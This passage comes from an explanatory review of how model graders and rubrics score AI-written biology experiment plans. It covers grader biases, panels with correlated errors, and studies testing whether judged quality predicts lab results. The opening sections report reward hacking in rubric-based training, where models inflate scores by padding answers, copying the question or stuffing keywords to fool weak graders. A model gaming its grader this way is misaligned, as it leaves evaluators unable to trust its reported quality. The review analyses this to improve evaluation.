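Training on a score eventually leads to *over-optimisation*, in which the score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. Goel and colleagues saw signs of this after about 120 training steps. The frozen grader's scores kept rising, but scores from Claude 4 Sonnet, which was not used in training, began to diverge from them. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the frozen grader's scores. Its efficiency scores also rose while Claude's fell, which is consistent with the experts' complaints about feasibility. Goel and colleagues used the machine learning model from step 100.

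In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the same problem on medical and scientific questions. Their models wrote answers rather than experimental plans, but were also trained with rubrics. The researchers trained one model on scores from a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another on scores from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three still stronger models then graded the answers with the same rubrics.

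With the weak grader, the training score rose sharply while the three stronger models' scores levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the rubric items that the weak grader had newly begun to pass. The share of these items rejected by all three stronger models rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end in medicine, and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

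The graders' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. They passed a criterion with several parts after finding only some of them, credited the answer with something it hadn't stated, or accepted a match that was too loose. For example, a grader making the first mistake would pass a liver-cell plan that had solvent-only wells but no known drug, when the criterion asked for both.

A better grader fixes only part of the problem, because the rubric can also be incomplete. When the three judges used the rubric, they preferred the answers of the medical model trained with the stronger grader to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubric mostly encouraged the model to add material, with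 about 90% of its weight on including something and only about 9% on getting facts right or leaving things out.

Models made these judgments, and the experts in Goel's study preferred the trained plans, so the decline isn't inevitable. The decline is still a strong reason to include criteria that a plan can fail because of something it adds. A liver-cell rubric could require, for example, that every experiment has a possible result that would change the conclusion. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes randomly leaving out some criteria each time the grader scores an answer, which should make it harder for a model to tailor its answers to a fixed list.

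A model can also earn points by repeating the question. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, found that 11.9% to 34.1% of the criteria in existing datasets could be inferred from the question alone. If a research goal requires human liver cells and a criterion checks for them, the model can pass by copying the phrase. Such criteria legitimately check whether a plan follows instructions, but they provide little evidence of skill in design. Wang and colleagues wrote the questions from each paper's aims and background and drew the reference answers from its methods and experiments, which cut the share of criteria that could be inferred from the question to 3.7%.

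### Longer plans

Model graders tend to give longer answers higher marks. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and rank all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places, even after they controlled for which model wrote it. Longer answers may sometimes deserve higher marks, since a plan long enough to describe its controls can be better than one without them. But a longer answer can also score well by accident. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) notes in an appendix that longer answers are more likely to contain the right keywords, and that its grader often rewarded keywords in the wrong context.

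Human judges have a length bias too. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, reports a bias of 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for human judges, so expert review alone won't remove it.

A length cap such as Goel's 750 words is easy to apply and worth having, because it stops a model from gaining marks by writing without limit. The model can still add steps and details within the cap, and the plans from Goel's trained model became more complicated while staying under it. A cap could also leave too little room for the exact volumes, timings and safety steps that a biology plan needs, so the evaluator may want to put those in an appendix that the grader uses only to check for errors.

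A detailed answer key may help more. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found neither length bias nor a preference for related models when graders marked exams with a rubric and an official answer. Without the rubric, scores rose and the graders agreed less with one another. However, a new experimental plan has no official answer to grade against.

### A grader's preference for its own style

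Ansari and colleagues also tested *self-preference*, a grader's tendency to favour its own answers. They compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The graders did not know which model had written each answer. Showing them the names slightly reduced the bias, and removing the rubric left it almost unchanged at 1.26 places, so the most likely cause is something in the answers, such as style or a familiar way of reasoning. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study can't show whether a model overrated its own work or the others underrated it.

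Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided that ambiguity by using criteria that software can check, such as whether a text contains commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some graders were over 50% more likely to mark it as passed if the answer was their own. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points out of 100. That figure is less certain because the reference was a majority vote of models.

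Limiting length doesn't solve this problem. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that graders' bias towards their own answers and those of related models stayed almost the same after controlling for length.

The effect of self-preference depends on how the scores are used. If a grader adds the same bonus to every plan from one agent, the bonus affects comparisons with other agents but not the ranking of that agent's own plans. In training, a bonus for familiar style can steer the model towards that style at the expense of substance. With self-grading, the model and its grader are also likely to miss the same faults. If the model lacks the information that compound X might absorb the dye's light, its frozen copy probably won't penalise a plan for ignoring that.

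Goel and colleagues tried to make the frozen grader more critical by having it list a plan's weaknesses before marking the items. This made it stricter and brought its marks closer to those of larger models such as Claude 4 Sonnet. Making the grader stricter is sensible, especially since Mahmoud and colleagues found that another grader from the same model family, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly passed 37% of all medical rubric items by the standard of their three judges. But a stricter grader isn't necessarily more accurate, and it can list only the weaknesses it recognises. Closer agreement with Claude is also weak evidence of agreement with experts, because Claude's kappa with them on overall preference was 0.08.

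### Why a panel doesn't cancel shared errors

Using several graders seems an obvious remedy, but averaging their marks removes only the errors that they don't share. When the errors of *n* equally accurate graders have an average correlation of *ρ* with each other, the panel contains about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent graders. As *n* grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/*ρ*.

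*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never all be wrong.

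Buying graders from different companies may not help much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three worth only

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models make more similar errors. The problem may even extend beyond language models of the usual kind: *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models repeated many of the language models' errors when both marked with rubrics.

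None of these studies graded biology plans, and graders may share more or fewer errors there. A calculation with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose each grader's score has a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, and the graders' scores have a correlation of 0.6 with each other. Averaging three of them raises the correlation with quality to

0.3 / √(0.6 + 0.4/3) ≈ 0.35.

The expected quality of the best-scored of 100 plans then rises from 0.75 to 0.88. An unlimited number of such graders would raise the correlation only to 0.39. Selection also favors plans that the remaining error scores too high, so the top-scored plan may have a flaw that every grader misses.

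Panels still have some value. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it, and was at least as accurate as its members. Hossain and colleagues got more independent information by mixing strong and weak models, with eleven models equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. But that panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone, so adding graders whose errors are more independent doesn't help if they make too many.

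In Goel's study, the majority vote of three models had a kappa of 0.30 with the experts, compared with 0.44 for GPT-5-Thinking alone. With only 100 goals, the difference could be due to chance, but it fits Kohli's finding that weaker members can make a panel worse. Before using a panel, an evaluator should test it and each of its members on a small set of plans with trusted marks.

### Keeping a grader out of training

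A held-out grader has no influence on the training reward. If the training score keeps rising after the held-out score stops rising, the developer has good reason to stop training. This check worked for Mahmoud and colleagues when the training grader was weak. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, but the weak grader's score gave no sign that training should end.

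A held-out grader that uses the same rubric will miss whatever the rubric leaves out, so Mahmoud and colleagues also needed judges who worked without one. Comparing the two graders' scores also can't reveal faults that both overlook. The gap between the scores therefore probably understates the over-optimisation. Choosing the version with the best held-out score also inflates that score, just as revising a rubric until agreement passes a threshold inflates the agreement.

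Goel and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet to choose among training methods and decide when to stop training, even though it agreed poorly with the experts' overall preferences. They used the experts only for one comparison at the end, which makes the 70% preference more trustworthy than any of the model scores. They note that developers of the most advanced models would also need human experts during development, because no stronger model could act as the held-out grader. Those experts should be different people from the ones who make the final comparison.

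## Whether judged quality predicts results

Held-out graders and fresh experts can show whether a score still matches careful judgement. A laboratory also needs to know whether high-scoring plans work. Measuring this predictive validity requires carrying out low-scoring plans as well as high-scoring ones, and no published study appears to have done this for biology.

### The missing comparison

*BioMARS 2.0* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic laboratory system that the team assessed with both protocol scores and laboratory experiments. They scored 376 written protocols using a rubric and expert review. Protocols from BioMARS scored 14.5% to 20.9% higher on average than those from a simpler literature-search system, depending on the language model. In a separate study, researchers tested six drugs that BioMARS had proposed for protecting laboratory-grown retinal tissue from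 injury, and three looked promising enough to test again. But the researchers did not run the scored protocols, so the project can't show whether higher-scoring protocols work better.

More often, a laboratory tests only the ideas that score best. The system in *Hakken* (2026) predicts missing links in a graph of biomedical knowledge. Experts chose three hypotheses for laboratory testing from almost 3,000 that the system had produced, and all three had a confidence above 0.8. Even if all three proved true, nobody would learn whether hypotheses with a confidence of 0.3 were any worse. This is an extreme case of restriction of range. Testing only the top-scoring ideas makes sense for a laboratory that wants discoveries, but it produces almost no evidence about whether the score predicts results.

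The nearest evidence comes from research on language models, from data analysis and from simulated laboratories.

### Research ideas before and after execution

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, ran the kind of study that biology lacks. They used 43 ideas for new ways of prompting language models, all of which reviewers had scored in an earlier study. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had written the other 24.

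Si and colleagues then randomly assigned each idea to a researcher, who spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. The researchers could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Finally, 58 reviewers scored the papers and code without knowing which ideas came from AI. Each paper had four or five reviews.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) points out that an experiment's result depends on the skill of whoever runs it as well as on the idea. Skill probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups here. The reviewers found the papers about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.48 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas), and the average mark for the code was the same.

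| Mean score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers scored effectiveness before the experiments by guessing whether the method would beat existing ones, and afterwards by judging whether it had. Scores for AI ideas fell by 1.88 points on this measure, while those for human ideas fell by 0.05. Scores for AI ideas also fell significantly further than those for human ideas on the other three measures. The second group of reviewers may have been stricter than the first, but that would have lowered the scores of human ideas too.

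The human ideas finished ahead on all four measures, but none of those differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once. Most become significant when all 181 reviews are counted separately, but reviews of the same paper aren't independent, so the per-idea result is more reliable. The study shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but it can't establish which group was better in the end.

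Scores can be too high for a whole group and still rank the ideas within it correctly, so Si and colleagues also correlated each group's scores before execution with its scores after execution.

| Correlation, before and after | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 AI ideas | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |
| 19 human ideas | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |

Nothing here suggests that a funder could have used the early scores to pick the best ideas. But with so few ideas the figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.17 for AI ideas' effectiveness runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, and even the −0.32 for excitement could be chance. Disagreement among reviewers also weakens any correlation. If both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.6, about what three NIH reviewers achieve across the full range of applications, a true correlation of 0.5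 would appear as

0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.6) = 0.3.

The early scores may therefore have had some value. A study would need about 85 ideas to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and these 43 projects already took about 4,400 hours of work.

### What the first reviewers missed

Before execution, reviewers often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was hard to predict. Reading the idea more carefully could not have shown whether they would succeed.

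Other oversights were more avoidable. Reviewers of the finished papers criticized weak baselines (the existing methods that a new one has to beat), unusual measures of success and high computing costs. The first reviewers had rarely mentioned such problems, although a proposal usually contains clues to them. One AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist, and the researcher had to drop it. Similar faults in the liver-cell plan would be leaving out the known drug or ordering a dye that nobody makes. A rubric can include items for these faults.

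Some plans also scored higher early on because they were ambitious. One AI proposal included a study with native speakers of several languages, which a reviewer praised as a possible major contribution. The researcher replaced the speakers with a model grader to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. In all, researchers replaced human studies this way in six AI ideas and in none of the human-written ones. Leaving those six out didn't change the main result, so these replacements account for only a small part of the drop in scores. A biologist could make the same mistake by giving a plan extra marks for an animal experiment that the laboratory can't afford.

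These results may not carry over to biology. All the ideas were about prompting, and newer models may write ideas that hold up better when tested, or more persuasive ones whose scores drop further. The gap between judged quality and results might also be larger in biology, where cells can die or a reagent can fail for reasons that have no counterpart in prompting research. But Si and colleagues' effectiveness score rewarded methods that worked. A score for a biological plan's design might predict whether the experiment gives a clear answer better than these scores predicted whether a method worked.

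Language model researchers can now automate some of this testing. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) reports that Si and others have since built software that carries out ideas for training language models, and that a search guided by the results beat standard methods. Biologists can't automate most experiments on living cells this way.

*HindSight* (2026) used an outcome that is easier to measure: whether an idea resembled research that other people later published. For ideas from a system that searched the literature, a model grader's feasibility scores had a correlation of 0.25 with this outcome, while the correlations were −0.29 for its novelty scores and −0.22 for its impact scores. The negative correlation for novelty is less worrying than it looks, because an idea that nobody else has thought of is unlikely to match other people's next papers,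 however good it is. The feasibility result is more encouraging, but resembling a published paper falls well short of showing that an idea works.

### A sound process and a correct result

A *process score*, unlike a plan-quality score, judges how someone did and documented the work, while an *outcome score* judges whether the result was correct. In the liver-cell experiment, a process grader would check that the researcher included the solvent-only wells, counted the living cells and repeated the work on three days. An outcome grader would compare the reported effect of X with its true effect. Nobody knows the true effect when the experiment is new, so evaluators would like to use process scores as a substitute for outcome scores.

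*BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri and colleagues, 2026) tested that substitute on microscope image analysis, using 16 tasks built from published biological studies. An agent receives the raw images and a biologist's request, for example to track bacteria through a time-lapse recording, and has to choose and run its own analysis.

The outcome score compares the agent's output with the study's results, for instance by measuring how much the agent's cell outlines overlap with the reference outlines. For the process score, Claude Sonnet 5 reads the code, logs and figures and grades them against an expert's rubric, with more weight on the more serious items. The rubric covers every stage from loading the data to writing the report, but not whether the final number is right.

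Across 282 runs by six agents, all using the same language model, process and outcome scores had a correlation of 0.29. It fell to 0.09 when Pan and colleagues excluded runs with an outcome score close to zero. The process score therefore mainly detected complete failures and did little to distinguish the more accurate runs among the rest. Grant reviewers have a similar weakness, since they agree more about poor applications than about good ones.

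Averaging over many runs didn't make the process and outcome rankings match. Agentic-J, an agent designed for image analysis, had the highest average process score of the six agents, at 0.87, but came fifth on outcome. Claude Code had the best average outcome but came third on process.

The model grader's errors don't obviously explain the mismatch between process scores and outcomes. A cell biologist marked 20 of the runs without seeing the grader's marks, and the two agreed on 87% of the items that both decided, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.67. The grader was somewhat lenient, passing 27% of the items that the biologist failed. But the biologist's own process scores had a correlation of −0.03 with the outcomes. The biologist gave process scores of 0.74 to 0.82 to five runs with outcome scores below 0.1.

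With only 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval around −0.03 is about −0.47 to 0.42, which is too wide to show that the biologist predicted outcomes worse than the model did. The result also doesn't show that hiring an expert would solve the problem. Reporting only the kappa of 0.67 would have made the score look good even though it barely predicted accuracy.

### Why a narrow range of scores matters

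Almost no run in BIABench had a process score below 0.5. Halving every score would narrow the range without changing its correlation with the outcome. But if the scores are close together because the runs really are similar, restriction of range makes them less reliable, as it does with grant scores. If reliability fell from 0.6 to 0.3, for example, a true correlation of 0.4 with the outcome would appear as about 0.22 instead of 0.31. The process score might therefore have correlated more strongly with the outcome in a wider mix of agents, including some that skipped quality checks.

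The rubric also contributed to the narrow range. According to the biologist, the 20 runs failed only 4% of the critical items, compared with 31% of the major items and 44% of the minor ones. Because the runs passed nearly all the critical items, those items did little to separate good runs from bad ones, and much of the difference between scores came from less important items. Rubrics for experimental plans will have the same problem once every agent has learned to mention controls and repeats.

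Some of the failures suggest better rubric items. Agents set thresholds for detecting objects without checking them against the images, or delivered tables that contradicted their own reports. A rubric could give credit for comparing a sample of the results with the raw images. Other failures may be harder to catch. On some tasks with three-dimensional or time-lapse images, no agent did well, and an agent can follow accepted practice at every step and still fail if that practice isn't good enough. Combining easy and hard tasks in one correlation could also hide a stronger link between judged quality and results within each task, which matters more to someone choosing between several runs of the same analysis.

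### A more encouraging result

*scBench-Long* (Diks, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also compared rubric scores with correct answers. Its 21 tasks use data from single-cell studies, which measure properties such as gene activity in individual cells. Agents had to work out a specific biological conclusion from the data, and they got it exactly right in only 125 of 1,068 runs (11.7%). Model graders scored each run's work against a rubric, and the average score was 75.9% for correct runs and 58.7% for incorrect ones.

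The correlation was 0.29, the same as in BIABench, but the score is more useful here. Because the outcome is yes/no and so few runs succeeded, even a grader that ranked every correct run above every incorrect one would reach a correlation of only about 0.61 if its scores followed a bell curve. A correct run had a higher rubric score than an incorrect one about 77% of the time.

The score was especially helpful among the highest-scoring runs. Of the 106 runs in the top tenth, 47 (44%) were correct, nearly four times the overall rate. A laboratory that could check only a few conclusions should start with those from the top tenth, although more than half of them would still be wrong.

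The rubrics probably explain much of the difference from BIABench. Diks and colleagues reproduced each answer and studied how agents went wrong, then wrote rubric items covering the specific steps each answer depends on. Nobody can prepare such a rubric for an experiment whose answer is unknown, so someone grading a new plan is in a position closer to that of the BIABench graders.

Both benchmarks also grade completed analyses, so the grader can see the code the agent ran and the figures it produced. Someone reading the liver-cell plan sees only what the researcher intends to do, and the cells don't yet exist. If anything, it should be harder to predict the outcome from the plan.

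### Plans compared with later decisions

*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) comes closest to comparing a plan's content with what happens later. Wan and Zhu built 52 simulated laboratories from the records of real ones in the life sciences, physical sciences and engineering. An agent designs its own experiments within a budget, and a second agent returns readings taken from the records or calculated from the laboratory's data. A model grader then compares the first agent's report with what the real laboratory eventually found.

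Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a plan before each run. Wan and Zhu checked how the plan handled each key decision in the task and how many of the available points the run later earned on that decision.

| How the plan dealt with the decision | Share of points earned in the run |
|---|---|
| Stated it in full | 87% |
| Stated only the principle | 66% |
| Did not mention it | 62% |

This is the best available evidence that a plan's content can predict results. The 25-point gap between the top and bottom rows is large, and results were only slightly better when a plan stated a principle without details than when it said nothing. This supports rubric items that require specifics, such as the exact control wells in the liver-cell plan rather than a promise of "appropriate controls". But part of the gap may exist because easy decisions are both easier to put in a plan and easier to get right, so adding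 detail to a plan wouldn't necessarily improve the run.

The bottom row shows a problem with judging an agent by its plan alone. A grader would give no credit for a decision that the plan left out, but the agent earned 62% of the points on such decisions because it could still make them during the run. This matters less when a person or a robot follows the plan exactly, since a control missing from the plan will also be missing from the experiment.

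Opus 5.5 also lost points on 11 decisions that its plans had stated in full. It carried out nine of them as planned but then misread the results or reported them badly, mistakes that scoring the plan could not have revealed.

A careful reviewer might have prevented some of the other failures. Of the 16 runs that scored zero on tasks with experiments, 12 failed because of a poor experimental decision, most often accepting an explanation without a test that could rule it out. In one task, a sugar measurement on oysters came out about 30% too low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and decided they were fine, but it never tested the one-microlitre sample transfer, which delivered only about 70% of the intended amount. A reviewer could check whether any plan includes a test that would distinguish between the likely explanations.

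These were still simulations, and a model scored them. About 76% of the readings came from the laboratories' records or from calculations fitted to their data, so the results are more realistic than a language model's guesses would be. But the simulation can't reproduce every way a new bench experiment might go wrong.

### Benchmark scores and beginners at the bench

By mid-2025, leading language models were beating experts on several biology benchmarks, including tests of protocol development and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models helped beginners do laboratory work. The benchmarks scored the models, while the trial measured what people achieved with the models' help, so it doesn't measure whether better plans give better results. The trial is relevant because safety evaluators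 often use benchmark scores to estimate what a beginner could do with a model.

Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups, one of 76 and one of 77. Both groups could use the internet, but only the group of 77 could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to work alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training but no protocols, and assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

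Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the completion rate by three quarters or more than doubled it.

The intermediate results were more favourable to the models. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. A later, unplanned analysis combining all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

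So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. When planning the trial's size, Hong and colleagues had assumed completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. They were too optimistic about what would work in the lab, as were the cancer researchers who forecast replications.

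High benchmark scores are compatible with a low completion rate. Benchmark questions are usually written by experts in technical language, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask and whether to trust the answer. The models also made mistakes, often suggesting the wrong DNA sequences and reagents in the cloning task. Part of the difficulty was physical skill, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Active Site ran the trial, and its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, compares the benchmarks to memorising a driver's manual.

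The trial is good evidence that an evaluator shouldn't convert a benchmark score directly into an estimate of what beginners can do. It is much weaker evidence that the models posed no risk, because its confidence interval includes a substantial benefit from using them. Today's models are also far more capable than those tested, and trained biologists may gain more from using models than the beginners did.

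Results at the bench can also be better than a test on a computer suggests. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. The robot succeeded in all three physical experiments, a higher success rate than the model had achieved in simulation. Three successes are weak evidence, because a method that works half the time would succeed three times in a row with a probability of one in eight. The physical results were probably better because the researchers showed the model its error messages until the instructions ran, whereas in simulation it didn't always check its own work. A score for the model's first draft would not have included the improvement from those corrections.

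## Using experiments already done as the answer key

Laboratories have finished many experiments whose results AI models have never seen. An evaluator can use these to test a model without new wet-lab work. The evaluator gives the model the information the researchers had beforehand and hides either a decision, such as which experiment they ran next, or a result, such as which of ten compounds worked best. The model's answer is then compared with the record.

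### Hidden decisions

LabBench, from the company Gamow Labs, has 20 tasks built from laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. (It is unrelated to LAB-Bench, an older benchmark from the research organisation FutureHouse.) Each task gives an agent the records that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision. The agent must commit to a next step, and a grader checks its answer against criteria based on what the laboratory decided.

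Reilly and colleagues ran five agents once on each task. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, while the other three met between 18.4% and 29.6%. Across all five, the agents met 47% of the criteria that required identifying something, such as what a measurement was, but only 21% of those that required choosing, committing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first. The best agent met 9% of the 70 criteria about experimental design. The top agents' overall score of about 41% is a poor guide to how well they plan experiments, because most of the criteria test something else.

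In one task, a laboratory was studying four treatments that kill cells. Fifteen minutes after treatment, one compound had activated genes controlled by NF-κB, a protein involved in inflammation and cell survival, far more strongly than the others. Nobody had tested whether this response helped to kill the cells or only accompanied their death. A researcher could find out by blocking NF-κB and adding the compound again. If the cells survived, NF-κB would be part of the cause. Four of the five agents designed a test of NF-κB but ranked it second, while it was first in the answer key.

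Reilly and colleagues then gave GPT-6 Astra a one-sentence hint to put first the experiment that could separate a cause from a bystander. Its score rose from 4 to 15 out of 20. They wrote similar hints for four other tasks in which every agent had got the central decision wrong, and GPT-6 Astra switched to the laboratory's decision each time. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably recall it.

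That conclusion is plausible because the hints contained no new biology. But someone who knew the answer wrote them. Working out which consideration matters most is a large part of choosing an experiment, and a researcher with a new problem has to do it without a hint. GPT-6 Astra also ran only once with each hint and once without, so some of its answers might have changed on a rerun even without a hint.

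Another of these tasks exposed a weakness in the scoring. The agents had to choose between two ways of cutting DNA into fragments with the enzyme Tn5. All five chose the condition whose most common fragment was longer and overlooked a large amount of uncut DNA. With a hint, GPT-6 Astra chose the same condition as the laboratory, but its score rose only from 35% to 40%. As in the LifeSciBench example, the most important item seems to have carried few points.

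### Was the laboratory right?

The laboratory's choice in the Tn5 task is easy to defend, because the uncut DNA is visible in the data. The ranking in the NF-κB task is more debatable. A careful researcher might first repeat the 15-minute measurement, since a test of NF-κB would be wasted if the original signal was a fluke. The records cannot show what would have happened if the laboratory had chosen differently.

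Biologists verified every LabBench task, which should catch plain mistakes. But a reviewer who sees the laboratory's answer may find it more obvious than it was at the time. A stronger check would be to give outside biologists the same records without the answer and ask them to decide. If they split evenly, the task has no single right answer. Comparing their scores with an agent's would also show how much of the agent's shortfall comes from poor judgement and how much from the peculiarities of one laboratory.

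Gamow Labs offers to produce such tasks at scale for partners, so it benefits if AI developers believe agents do badly and could improve with the right data. It also reworked any task a model passed too easily, which lowers the scores. The findings may still be correct, but an evaluator without a commercial interest should try to reproduce them.

### Changes that scientists made to protocols

Benchling, whose software biologists use to plan and record laboratory work, has a larger set of hidden decisions. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) contains 149 tasks based on the differences between published protocols and versions that scientists had modified for their own experiments. The model receives a published protocol and a scientist's question about it. The rubric checks whether the answer accounts for how a change affects later steps. For example, a scientist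 who moves the liver-cell experiment to larger wells also needs more cells, more dye and perhaps a longer wash.

Scientists often arrive at such modifications by trial and error, as Benchling's president explains in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, so a change they kept has probably worked at least once. That makes it better evidence than a record of a single choice. But some changes reflect only what the lab had on hand that day. To filter these out, at least two scientists with doctorates reviewed each task, and Sivakumar and colleagues kept only tasks rated highly for relevance and accuracy. *K-Bench* (2026), which uses real requests from scientists, describes the trade-off in both benchmarks as giving up a clean answer key to stay close to real work.

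Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 59.2%, and the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. As in LabBench, the models were better at drawing conclusions from evidence than at judging which approach an expert would consider best. Only four of the 149 tasks are mainly about proposing a follow-up experiment, but 38 are about finding faults in a plan, which is close to what a plan grader does.

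The grader was GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the nine models tested. When Claude Opus 5 regraded 20 of the tasks, it raised scores by 5.7 points on average but its own scores by 10.6, which looks like self-preference. Claude ranked first with either grader, so the choice of grader doesn't explain its lead. Sivakumar and colleagues did not test human experts on the tasks, and they acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model's advice improves experiments. Benchling also offers to help companies evaluate and improve AI, so it has a commercial interest similar to Gamow Labs'.

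### Plans that a simulator can run

A simulator removes much of the doubt about whether the reference answer was the best one. In 50 tasks from *BenchBench-Cloning* (Sivakumar, Ciaccia and colleagues, 2026), the agent receives a request for a particular DNA molecule and a list of starting materials, both taken from laboratory notebooks. It writes a cloning protocol, which the simulator runs. As in LABBench2's cloning tasks, any route can pass if the requested molecule is the only final product.

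GPT-6 Astra did best, but only 27.0% of its protocols passed. Given ten attempts at each task, it solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once. Most failures came from practical details, such as primer pairs that could not work at the same temperature. A laboratory with a good simulator could discard many of the failing protocols before ordering any DNA.

In another 15 tasks, the agent starts from a scientific question and must decide which DNA constructs an experiment needs. One experiment tests whether ribosomes, the structures that build proteins, read past a stop signal in a gene. The gene for a light-producing firefly protein lies after the stop signal, so light suggests that they read past it. But ribosomes could also produce light by stopping and then starting again further along. The experiment therefore needs a control construct, with a second stop signal that closes the firefly gene's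 reading frame, to distinguish the two explanations.

The eight agents submitted 39 sets of constructs for this task. Of these, 38 contained correct versions of the other four constructs, but none contained the control. In their written answers, several agents mentioned restarting but did not plan to measure it. A grader that gave credit for discussing alternative explanations would have rewarded those answers. Sivakumar and colleagues warn that a failing submission typically reads like a complete, well-reasoned plan, and that only someone who already knows what the experiment requires will notice the mistake.

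### Hidden results

Evaluators can also hide an experiment's result and ask a model to predict it. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) had specialists write 405 questions about experiments in biology, chemistry and physics, half of them on biology. Each question describes a set-up and asks for the outcome as a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation. The 15 models tested, the newest from late 2025, could not search the web.

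The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and experts answering questions in their own fields were right about 20% of the time. These scores are low, since someone who guessed on the multiple-choice questions and got all the others wrong would score about 10% if each multiple-choice question had one correct option out of four. But researchers usually run experiments because they can't predict the results, so even a perfect reasoner would probably miss many of these questions.

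The experts were much better than the models at recognising which of their own predictions to trust. They rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The models' accuracy stayed at around 20% however feasible they rated the questions.

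The 80% can apply to only a minority of questions. If the experts were right 20% of the time overall and at least 5% of the time at every rating, at most a fifth of their answers can have come from the 80% group, because

(0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.05) = 0.20.

The experts judged that most of the questions could be answered only by running the experiment. The models were more accurate on the questions that the experts rated as feasible to predict. A laboratory could therefore ask its biologists which outcomes are predictable and use a model's predictions only for those.

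### Calibration

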